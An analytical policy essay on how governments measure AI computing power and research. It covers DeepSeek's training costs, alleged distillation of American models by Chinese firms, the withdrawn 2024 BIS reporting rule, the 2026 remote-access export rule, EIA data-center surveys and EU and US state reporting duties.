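CAISI's evaluations have an advantage over developers' own results because the company that built the model doesn't choose the tests. But the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also runs the export controls that are supposed to keep China behind. That gives other governments a reason to want the tests repeated elsewhere, though it isn't evidence of bias. CAISI also compares only publicly released models, and because it tests finished models, its results can't show how much compute or how many attempts a laboratory needed to build one.

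### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

Outsiders cannot see much of what a laboratory learns. A failed experiment can save a company from wasting compute on the same idea again, but companies rarely publish failures. They also keep successful methods secret, and 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code. CSIS notes that American companies had already discovered, but not disclosed, some of the techniques that DeepSeek published. An observer who dated these discoveries by publication would have credited them to China. Public benchmark results can also lag behind a laboratory's progress, since it may reach a score with an internal model well before it releases a model that can match it.

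The reaction to DeepSeek shows how outsiders can go wrong when they focus on one of the few numbers a developer discloses. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported in its paper on the V3 model that training had taken 2,788,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. After DeepSeek released its next model, R1, in January 2025, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Many commentators took DeepSeek's efficiency as proof that developers didn't need huge numbers of advanced chips, a conclusion that CSIS rejects.

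The reported chip time was believable. Epoch AI estimates that training a later version of V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second over the hours DeepSeek reported, or roughly a third of the H100's peak 16-bit speed. That rate is plausible for a large training run on H800s, which are H100s with slower links between chips. American researchers also reproduced some of DeepSeek's results.

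Outsiders then tried to estimate DeepSeek's total hardware. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, cited anonymous industry sources who put the total at 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, made up of 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. It estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

That is nearly 300 times the $5.576 million, but the two figures don't conflict, because the smaller one is the cost of renting chips for V3's training run and the larger one is the cost of buying a fleet that the companies could use for years. They could use it for experiments, failed runs, other models, customers and High-Flyer's trading. With 10,000 H800s, DeepSeek could have finished the V3 run in under 12 days. The run used about 0.6% of the 438 million chip-hours that the whole estimated fleet could supply in a year.

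CSIS quotes the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the cost of the final run "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost". The figure does help with the narrower task of estimating what another developer would have to spend to repeat the run once it knew the method. To judge whether export controls are limiting Chinese research, a government needs to know the size of DeepSeek's computing fleet and the share of it that goes to research, but nobody outside DeepSeek could give that share.

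It was also unclear which types of chip DeepSeek used. Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any it owned. Ben Thompson, an industry analyst, pointed out that many of DeepSeek's techniques make the most sense on chips with slow links between them, which supports the company's statement that it used H800s. CSIS accepts this as strong evidence about V3, but not as proof that DeepSeek owned no H100s.

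A reporting law could run into the same problem in the United States. If companies had to report only the cost of training a model, they could truthfully give the smaller cost of the final training run alone. To learn about research, the government would have to require separate figures for final training runs, all other experiments and the compute used to serve customers.

### How much comes from distillation?

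In distillation, a developer trains a model on answers from a stronger one. If Chinese companies rely heavily on distilling American models, a short lag behind those models partly reflects how well the companies can learn from them, and is weaker evidence about the companies' own research.

Officials and developers disagree about how much distillation matters. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation from November, cites a US official who said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI has narrowed. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All of these sources are anonymous,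 and none gave a figure for distillation's contribution.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that the practice is widespread. In one project, university researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to further train one of Alibaba's models. The documents don't show how much worse China's leading models would be without such data. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

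The largest published counts of alleged distillation come from Anthropic. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a think tank that works on US technological competition, collects the company's allegations. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The counts cover different periods, and no outside body has verified them.

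The alleged totals are also a poor guide to results. Alibaba's is more than eight times Moonshot's, but Moonshot led the open-weight ranking in December. A few thousand well-chosen answers may be more useful than millions of routine ones. SCSP itself accepts that Chinese companies have made real engineering gains, and that benchmark data can't separate these from the effects of distillation.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. One unnamed source partly blamed American companies' improved safeguards against distillation. This gives the American view some support, because the delay suggests that Z.AI had been relying on answers from American models. But a new US rule restricting Chinese access to chips abroad took effect on November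 19, and the same source said it could push the release into 2027. From now on, it will be difficult to tell the effects of the two measures apart.

Mandatory reports from American developers could supply part of the answer. They could list how many suspected distillation requests each developer received, when the requests came, which skills they targeted and when the accounts lost access. Officials could then check whether Chinese models improved most in those skills, and whether companies that lost access slowed down more than others. The comparison would have to account for access to chips.

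The most direct evidence is in China. A developer there could state what share of its training data came from American models, or train the same model with and without that data and compare the results. American law can't require either. An American laboratory could run a similar experiment on an open-weight Chinese model, but this would show only how much distillation can achieve, not how much any Chinese company had done.

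## What did the United States ask AI companies to report in 2024?

The United States came closest to mandatory reporting in 2024. The Commerce Department surveyed AI developers in January, and in September it proposed a rule that would have required the largest to report every quarter. One stated purpose was to inform decisions about American competitiveness, but most of the questions were about safety and security. The quarterly reports never began, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that the rule was based on.

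### The power to compel answers

The survey and the proposed rule both relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over American industry for national defense. Recent presidents have used it to prioritize vaccine contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic and to support munitions producers after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

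Section 705 of the act lets the president demand information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", according to the notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. The president can also require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The power expressly extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The president decides what is necessary, so officials don't have to suspect a company of wrongdoing before they question it.

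Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises it and also runs export controls. BIS regularly sends compulsory questionnaires, called industrial base surveys, to firms in sectors important to defense, often at the request of the armed services, NASA or another agency. In 2024 it also surveyed companies about older-generation chips.

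To apply the power to AI, BIS had to connect AI models with defense. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that more capable models would improve these products. Other countries were putting such models into their military equipment, so American suppliers would have to do the same to stay competitive. BIS concluded that the government needed to know how many American companies were developing the models, or had the hardware to do so, and whether it should stimulate more development.

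### The order and the first survey

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 created two reporting duties. One applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters. They also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The other duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power.

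On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning frontier AI models. Any developer BIS had overlooked would not have received it. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (BIS, 2024) later called the survey a pilot. When BIS described the survey that September, it did not give the number of recipients or any results, so outsiders can't judge how much the government learned from the only mandatory survey that took place.

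### How the quarterly reports would have worked

BIS published the proposed rule on September 11, 2024 and accepted comments until October 11. BIS wanted an ongoing assessment of the AI industry so that officials would have up-to-date facts when they set policy on the "international competitiveness" of American industry and on how well it could meet defense needs.

The rule covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organization formed under American law, including universities and nonprofits. It also covered those organizations' foreign branches but did not mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so an American cloud company might have avoided reporting a cluster in Malaysia by having a Malaysian subsidiary own it.

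Two activities would have triggered a report:

- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second

A company would have notified BIS by email if it had done either of these during the quarter or planned to do so in the next six months. Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The April 15 notice, for example, would have had to include everything planned up to October 15.

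BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete notice or answer. If BIS only wanted clarification, the company would have had seven days to respond, though it could have asked for more time.

If a company had filed a notice but had nothing new to report, it would have had to confirm this every quarter. After seven confirmations in a row, it could have stopped until it had something to report. The confirmations would have been useful for statistics because officials could have told whether a company had stopped building or had just not responded.

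The timetable would have given the government several months' warning of most large training runs, but a company could have started and finished a short run before its next notice was due. If a company had decided on April 16 to start a run immediately and finished it 29 days later, its next notice would have been due on July 15, two months after the run ended.

The follow-up questions had to cover at least four topics:

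- current and planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including how the company protected the training process from sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives
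- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns

All answers would have been confidential under the DPA, which lets the government publish such information only if the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense.

### What the thresholds meant in chips

The cluster threshold did not specify a numerical precision, and the number of chips needed to reach it depends heavily on which one applies. At the H100 speeds used earlier for China's national total, the calculation is:

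- at 16-bit precision, 10²⁰ ÷ 9.89 × 10¹⁴ gives about 101,000 H100s
- at 8-bit precision, 10²⁰ ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵ gives about 50,500 H100s

The larger cluster's servers would need about 129 megawatts and the smaller one's about 64, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips. An owner of 75,000 H100s could have argued that the rule didn't apply. BIS could have replied that a "theoretical maximum" means the chip's fastest mode, but the text was unclear on this point. It was clear that companies had to ignore sparsity, a shortcut that raises a chip's advertised speed by skipping some zeros, and count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

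The machines in a cluster also had to be "transitively connected", meaning that a chain of fast links joined them. A company with 20,000 H100s in each of ten cities, and no fast links between the cities, would have owned 200,000 chips but had no cluster to report.

The two thresholds are reasonably consistent, since a cluster exactly at its threshold, running at 40% of its peak speed, could complete a training run at the model threshold in about 29 days (10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds), or 12 such runs a year. At 16-bit precision, each run would use about 70 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, each run would cost about $140 million.

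BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Even if 15 companies reported, that would average 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's full-time work. The range is surprisingly wide, since less than eight months earlier BIS had surveyed the developers it knew of. BIS may have kept it vague to protect the developers' answers.

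### What the answers would have shown about competition

The questions would have produced a lot of information about whether American models were safe and well protected, but much less about how the United States compared with China.

| Information needed to compare countries | Would the 2024 proposal have supplied it? |
|---|---|
| Very large training runs | Yes, often months in advance |
| Location and computing power of clusters | The 2023 order required it, but it was not among the four topics |
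| Abilities of unreleased models | Partly, through red-team results |
| Compute used for smaller experiments | No separate figure |
| Research spending and staff | Not among the four topics |
| Foreign customers renting compute | Not among the four topics |

The rule oddly left out the item in the second row. The order required companies to report the location and total computing power of each large cluster, but all four topics in the rule were about models. BIS could still have asked for the location and computing power, because the four topics were a minimum. Even without those details, a notice would have shown that a cluster above the threshold existed.

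The order had included clusters that a company already possessed, whereas the rule applied to those it was acquiring or developing. A company that finished building a cluster before the rule took effect might never have had to report it. Officials who added up the notices would then have counted new construction but missed some existing clusters.

Red-team results could have been valuable because they could have covered unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. BIS wanted results on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and models' ability to copy themselves. An official who saw these results every quarter would have known more about the most advanced American models than any public benchmark could show, at least in these areas.

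BIS proposed to ask AI companies for less information about research, though, than it asks of other industries. Most of its industrial base surveys include questions about employment, supply chains, finances, production, research and development, investment, competitive outlook and export controls, according to the Federal Register notice. A government would need similar information to assess a national lead in AI. BIS could have reused many questions from its earlier surveys, and the proposed rule did not prevent it from adding them later.

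BIS seems to have chosen these questions more because of the order than because of any limit on its legal power. Three of the proposed rule's four topics repeat the order's requirements almost word for word, and the fourth is a broad category for other safety and security matters. When BIS announced the proposal, Under Secretary Alan Estevez said it would help officials understand the "capabilities and security" of the most advanced systems. Thea Kendler, another senior Commerce official, spoke of identifying capabilities that emerge at the frontier of research.

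In the notice, BIS also used "international competitiveness" more narrowly than people usually do in debates about China. It wanted to know whether American defense suppliers would have good and reliable models to build into their products. It did not plan to compare the answers with a rival's figures, which the rule would not have produced. If a Chinese developer had rented an American cluster for a run above 10²⁶ operations, the cluster's owner might have reported the cluster, but none of the four topics would have required it to name the developer. Commerce dealt with foreign cloud customers in a separate proposal that year.

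### Is compute the right trigger?

In October 2024, the Center for Data Innovation objected to the rule's use of compute to decide who had to report. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* agreed that collecting data on the AI industry would help the government understand American capabilities and weaknesses. But the Center considered compute a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with a lot of compute may be harmless and a better-designed model trained with less may be dangerous. It proposed thresholds based on performance, which BIS would update as AI changed. It also pointed out that the AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) already recommended judging models by their capabilities.

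Later models support part of this objection. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.1 took about one twenty-eighth of the computation that would have triggered the model threshold. Even if all 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and its parent company had been H100s in a single cluster, they would have fallen just short of the cluster threshold at 8-bit precision. An American laboratory of the same size could have built a comparable model without filing a report. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is also about a third below the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations, though OpenAI might still have had to report because of a cluster or another training run.

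However, a performance threshold could not reliably have triggered notices about planned training runs. The rule covered plans up to six months ahead, and a company can estimate a run's compute before it starts but can't know how well the finished model will perform. Test scores are also easier to manipulate than compute, which officials can check against purchase records, electricity use and cloud bills.

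The objection is also weaker when the aim is to compare countries' resources, because the government is then interested in compute itself, not in using it as a proxy for danger. The choice of threshold still matters, since a high one leaves out smaller clusters and efficient developers. BIS expected to update its thresholds over time, which answers the complaint that they were static. But if BIS raised the threshold, the number of reporting companies could fall while the industry grew.

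The Center for Data Innovation also worried about open-source projects, whose contributors may work informally and in several countries, so that nobody clearly owns the model. Few informal groups would have reached the threshold, because a training run that large would have cost about $140 million. The concern is stronger for large companies' open-weight models, because anyone can download public weights and a list of who possesses them would not be useful.

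Another option is to base the reporting duty on the size of the company, as some states have since done with revenue. This would be better for measuring research, because a company above the threshold would have to report however it divided its work. Under the model threshold, a laboratory could run 1,000 experiments of 10²⁴ operations each, ten times the threshold in total, without any single run requiring a notice. The cluster threshold might have covered that laboratory, but only if it had enough of its chips in one place.

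For a national comparison, the best trigger for reporting is probably a company's total AI compute, including what it rents. A revenue threshold could miss a new laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell, and it would cover large companies that do little AI research. If the compute threshold were 50,000 H100e, the company with 200,000 chips in ten cities would have to report, and so would a start-up that rented that much compute. Small developers with unusually efficient methods would still fall below the threshold, so a government would need another way to find them, such as CAISI's tests of released models.

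### What is left of it

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The proposal lost its main basis, because the order had supplied the thresholds and most of the questions.

The government's power to require these reports comes from section 705, not from the order, and it still uses that power. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon began a section 705 survey of about 500 manufacturers in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). They want to find out why qualifying 3D-printed parts for military use costs so much and takes so long. BIS could probably send AI developers a new survey in the same way, without a new law or executive order.

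But most of the DPA is temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that never expire, and section 705 is not one of them. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the act's authorization lapsed from October to November 2025. Congress then restored it until January 30, 2026, and later extended it to September 30. A quarterly reporting system that depended on the act could have lost its legal basis during the lapse, when the October notices were due.

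The latest extension runs to December 11, 2026, according to the text of the stopgap law in the Congressional Record (2026). The survey power is therefore still in force in early December, but it will expire in less than a week unless Congress acts again. A House bill would extend the act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41-0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

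## What must be reported today, and what is missing?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a complete official count of its own AI compute, and no reporting law in either place requires companies to report how much of it they use for research. Governments collect some relevant information under laws with other purposes. American export controls produce records of some chips sent abroad, and an energy survey proposed in November 2026 would cover large American data centers. European and U.S. state laws deal with the safety of the most powerful models.

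### Chips sent to five countries

The newest reporting duty took effect on November 19, 2026, when BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026). It is an interim final rule, so companies must already comply, though BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. BIS said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The rule was designed to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting chips in other countries, not to measure anyone's compute.

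Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. They are exempt if the buyer or final user, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered in the United States, but BIS then requires a report.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (2026) lists what goes into it:

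- the names, addresses and phone numbers of every party to the transaction and of their ultimate parents
- the final destination
- the product's name, export classification and processing performance

The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Stan writes that the exempt American companies file them, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file them. 日本時事新聞 also names the exporter, so the law firm's account is probably right.

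These details are much better than customs records for measuring compute. The reports identify the product and its performance, so analysts don't have to guess the number of chips from their dollar value. They also name both the parent company and the destination, which separates ownership from location. If the reports include quantities, BIS could use them to keep a good running total of new American-owned AI compute in the five countries.

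That total would cover only a small part of the world's stock. When an American company buys chips and installs them in Texas, nothing crosses a border, so nobody files an export report. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The exemption report also excludes shipments to countries outside the five.

BIS expects the whole rule to add a net 970 or so reports a year and 440 hours of work, or about 27 minutes per report. The withdrawn 2024 proposal would have taken new respondents 5,000 hours. BIS has put the filing instructions on a separate web page and warns that they may change, which could make reports hard to compare from year to year.

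Older export rules add to these records. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer is in a third country, as BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) requires chip factories to report on some of their newer and riskier customers.

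A third rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026), covers licenses to sell certain chips in China. Applicants must certify, among other things, that they will ship no more than half as many of these chips to China as to American customers. To check this, BIS would need the company's domestic sales figures for the same chip, which its other export rules don't require.

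Some receiving countries keep records too. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave or pass through the country, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). In November 2026, its trade ministry was checking whether the company Speedmatrix had lawfully re-exported chips it had imported. Permit records could help explain why China records far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia records as exports to China. But the Malaysian government holds these records, and an exporter who hides a shipment from customs is unlikely to apply for a permit.

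### Chinese customers of foreign data centers

Until November 2026, a data center in Malaysia could rent American chips to a Chinese company without asking BIS. The bureau concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The interim final rule narrows that position considerably.

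An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator must get the license. Data centers that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license if they want to continue.

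BIS measures the amount in total processing performance (TPP), with a threshold of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100, that is about 989 × 16 at 16-bit precision or 1,980 × 8 at 8-bit, and both come to roughly 15,800. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity of the cluster threshold in the 2024 proposal. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s.

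This threshold is low compared with the largest clusters, but 760 H100s are still useful for research. At the speed per chip implied by DeepSeek's figures for V3, they could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3.1 in a little over five months. BIS also adds up compute across linked data centers, including those that share work over digital connections, so a provider can't avoid the rule just by splitting its chips among small linked sites.

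Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which is another way to stay below the threshold. It also recommends that the industry consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up compute. If BIS applies the threshold to each customer separately, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s from one operator without a license.

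In the earlier example, an American cloud company owns a data center in Malaysia and rents all of it to a Chinese developer. Because the owner is American, the exporter doesn't need the license that Malaysia would otherwise require and files a report instead. But the other license requirement applies if the Chinese customer uses more than 12 million TPP. BIS would then know the owner, the location and the customer, three of the facts that published estimates most often confuse. If the data center were in Virginia, the sale of the chips would not be an export, and BIS would probably learn none of this. A separate 2024 proposal on identifying foreign cloud customers would have covered that case.

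Data center operators must also check who owns or controls their customers. 日本時事新聞 reports that the control extends to customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company or supply models to it. Operators have to gather a lot of information for these checks, but most of it reaches BIS only if the operator or exporter applies for a license. If all the customers are Singaporean, for example, BIS does not receive the customer list.

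Operators may also hesitate to apply. BIS holds that its earlier rules already covered a data center if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of its compute, though Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". By applying, an operator with such a customer would give BIS evidence of what the bureau may consider a past violation. The operator could quietly end the contract instead, and BIS's records would then understate how much foreign compute Chinese companies had used.

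One exemption requires information about what the compute is for. A data center doesn't need a license for compute that it supplies only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, provided that someone reports it. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify, even if they also make recommendations. The reports could show how much rented compute goes to, for example, a Chinese social media company's video feed rather than its language models. No other part of the rule separates uses of compute in this way.

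### Electricity

The closest thing to a national register of US data centers may come from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics. On November 27, 2026, it proposed an annual survey of every US data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the EIA expects 1,400 responses a year to the new Form EIA-872, which would take respondents 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours each. At the agency's rate of $94.94 an hour, that time would cost them $1.16 million a year.

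The EIA has not stated in its notice whether companies would have to answer Form EIA-872. In April, TechRepublic cited a reply from the EIA to Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley in reporting that the agency was moving toward its first mandatory national survey of data centers' energy use. The form still needs approval from the White House budget office, and comments are open until January 26, 2027. Until the EIA settles whether companies must answer, the form is not an example of mandatory reporting.

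The EIA also hasn't listed the questions, which it describes in the notice as covering energy use and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics". Three voluntary pilots it launched in March 2026 give a better idea. They covered Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia together with Washington, DC, where the agency identified 196 companies operating data centers. The topics were energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, cooling and "server metrics". Server metrics matter most for measuring AI, because most data centers hold ordinary servers, and electricity use alone can't show which ones have AI chips.

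Every eight H100s need 10.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt can power about 780 of them, before cooling and networking. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 78,000 H100s or none, and a survey without a question about chips would show the same capacity in both cases.

Even so, operators' reports would improve on satellite images, which reveal a building's cooling capacity but not how many of its racks are in use. A report of both design capacity and actual consumption would help show whether a building was full or mostly empty.

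Delay is a bigger weakness. The EIA plans to run the survey in 2027 and ask about the previous year. If American compute grows as fast as Stanford HAI's world total, 3.3-fold a year, the stock at the end of 2026 will be about 30% of the stock at the end of 2027. An annual survey can give a reliable base for other estimates, but officials would need more frequent data to track competition between countries.

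The EIA grew out of a similar problem. During the oil embargo of 1973–74, federal officials relied heavily on the oil industry's own figures, which many members of Congress distrusted. Congress gave the government wider powers to collect energy data in 1974 and created the agency three years later. The companies with the best figures on AI compute likewise have a stake in the policies that depend on those figures. Compute is harder to measure than oil, however, because a new model of chip can be twice as useful as the one before it.

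In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the body that writes grid reliability standards to cover "computational loads", meaning the power demand of servers and other computing hardware, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). The standards might produce useful technical data about large data centers, but they concern grid stability, which doesn't depend on whether a server is training a model or storing photographs.

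The EU already has a compulsory version of the energy survey, which applies to data centers from 500 kilowatts, half the American threshold.

### Models

The EU's AI Act is the only law in this group that directly requires developers to report the amount of compute used to train a model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The developer must also document the operations used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

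The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one BIS proposed in 2024. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 is above the European threshold but below the BIS one, and DeepSeek-V3.1, at 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, is below both.

The act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A Chinese developer that offered a large enough model in Europe would have to tell the Commission about its training compute, which no American agency can require. The Commission could therefore get comparable figures for American and Chinese models, though not for Chinese models sold only in China. It doesn't ask any developer for a separate total of the compute used in experiments. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a laboratory could argue that the act doesn't cover a model it uses only internally.

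American states require developers to report on risk rather than resources. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries can cover unreleased models, much like the red-team results in the 2024 proposal, but they needn't include compute figures.

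New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. The act sets the same revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster noted in July that the Illinois law was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its safety framework without measuring how much compute the company has.

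The federal government's arrangements for models are formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and an October article in *Lawfare* described the result as a licensing system in practice. Other companies that saw this happen may not feel free to refuse early access.

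Officials with such access can test a model shortly before its public release, but the laboratory may have already used it internally for months. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the government also asks how much compute a model needed.

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a second set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. The group includes the largest seller of AI chips and several of the largest users, so these companies could supply most of the data for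 a national count of AI computing power. The commitments made public so far cover safety and controls but do not address how much computing power each company has.

### What China's government collects

The Chinese government evidently gathers figures on computing capacity, since the National Data Administration publishes a national total and Inner Mongolia has a total of its own. The ministries may well have more detailed data than they publish. A target such as the 300 exaflops set for 2025 would also be hard to manage without regular reports from the regions.

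Chinese officials have also asked companies about their purchases of American chips. Reuters reported in August 2025 that officials had summoned Tencent, ByteDance and other companies to explain why they were buying Nvidia's H20. That December, the Financial Times reported that regulators were discussing requiring buyers of the more powerful H200 to apply for approval and explain why Chinese chips couldn't meet their needs. These applications would give Beijing a record of the largest legal buyers and, to some extent, of where Chinese chips fall short, but they wouldn't cover smuggled chips.

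China's main reporting duty for models covers services rather than research. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. On paper, then, Chinese regulators have no more right than American ones to a list of unreleased models. In practice they can summon and question companies, as they did with the H20 buyers, so the written rules are probably a poor guide to how much they know.

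### Who holds which facts

The table lists the facts needed to compare two countries and shows which of these duties cover each one. "None" means that no duty described here covers the fact, though a government may learn it in another way.

| Fact | US federal government | US states | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | BIS: some exports. EIA: possibly, from 2027 | None | None | National total |
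| Location | BIS: destinations of reported exports. EIA: sites of 1 megawatt or more, from 2027 | None | Sites of 500 kilowatts or more | Regional totals |
| Ownership | BIS: buyers and their parent companies, for reported exports | None | Data-center owners and operators | Some buyers of American chips |
| Cloud customers | BIS: Chinese customers above 12 million TPP, outside the US | None | None | None |
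| Research share of compute | None | None | Training compute of large models only | None |
| AI research staff | None | None | None | None |
| Unreleased models | Access up to 30 days before release, voluntary | California: risk summaries. New York, from 2027: safety incidents | Notice at 10²⁵ operations, for models headed for the European market | None |

The largest gaps are in reporting on research. The US Census Bureau runs a compulsory survey that asks companies about their research spending and staff, but it was not designed to single out the people who develop AI models. The lack of a figure for research compute is a more serious gap, because a company that adds chips may be using them only to serve more customers.

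Even the fuller rows of the table don't add up to a total, because different agencies hold the data and the law restricts what they can share. The EIA would publish only aggregates from its survey, and a 2018 statistical confidentiality law would prevent it from giving BIS a named company's answers for use in enforcement. BIS must keep its license records confidential. California's incident reports go to a state emergency office, and the European Commission must protect the trade secrets that developers give it.

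The units don't match either. BIS counts TPP, the EIA would count electricity, the Commission counts the total operations in a training run, and China's national figure is in operations per second at an unstated precision. No agency is currently responsible for combining the American records, which would require permission to see both the BIS and EIA files, a common identifier for each data center, and a list of the chips inside it.

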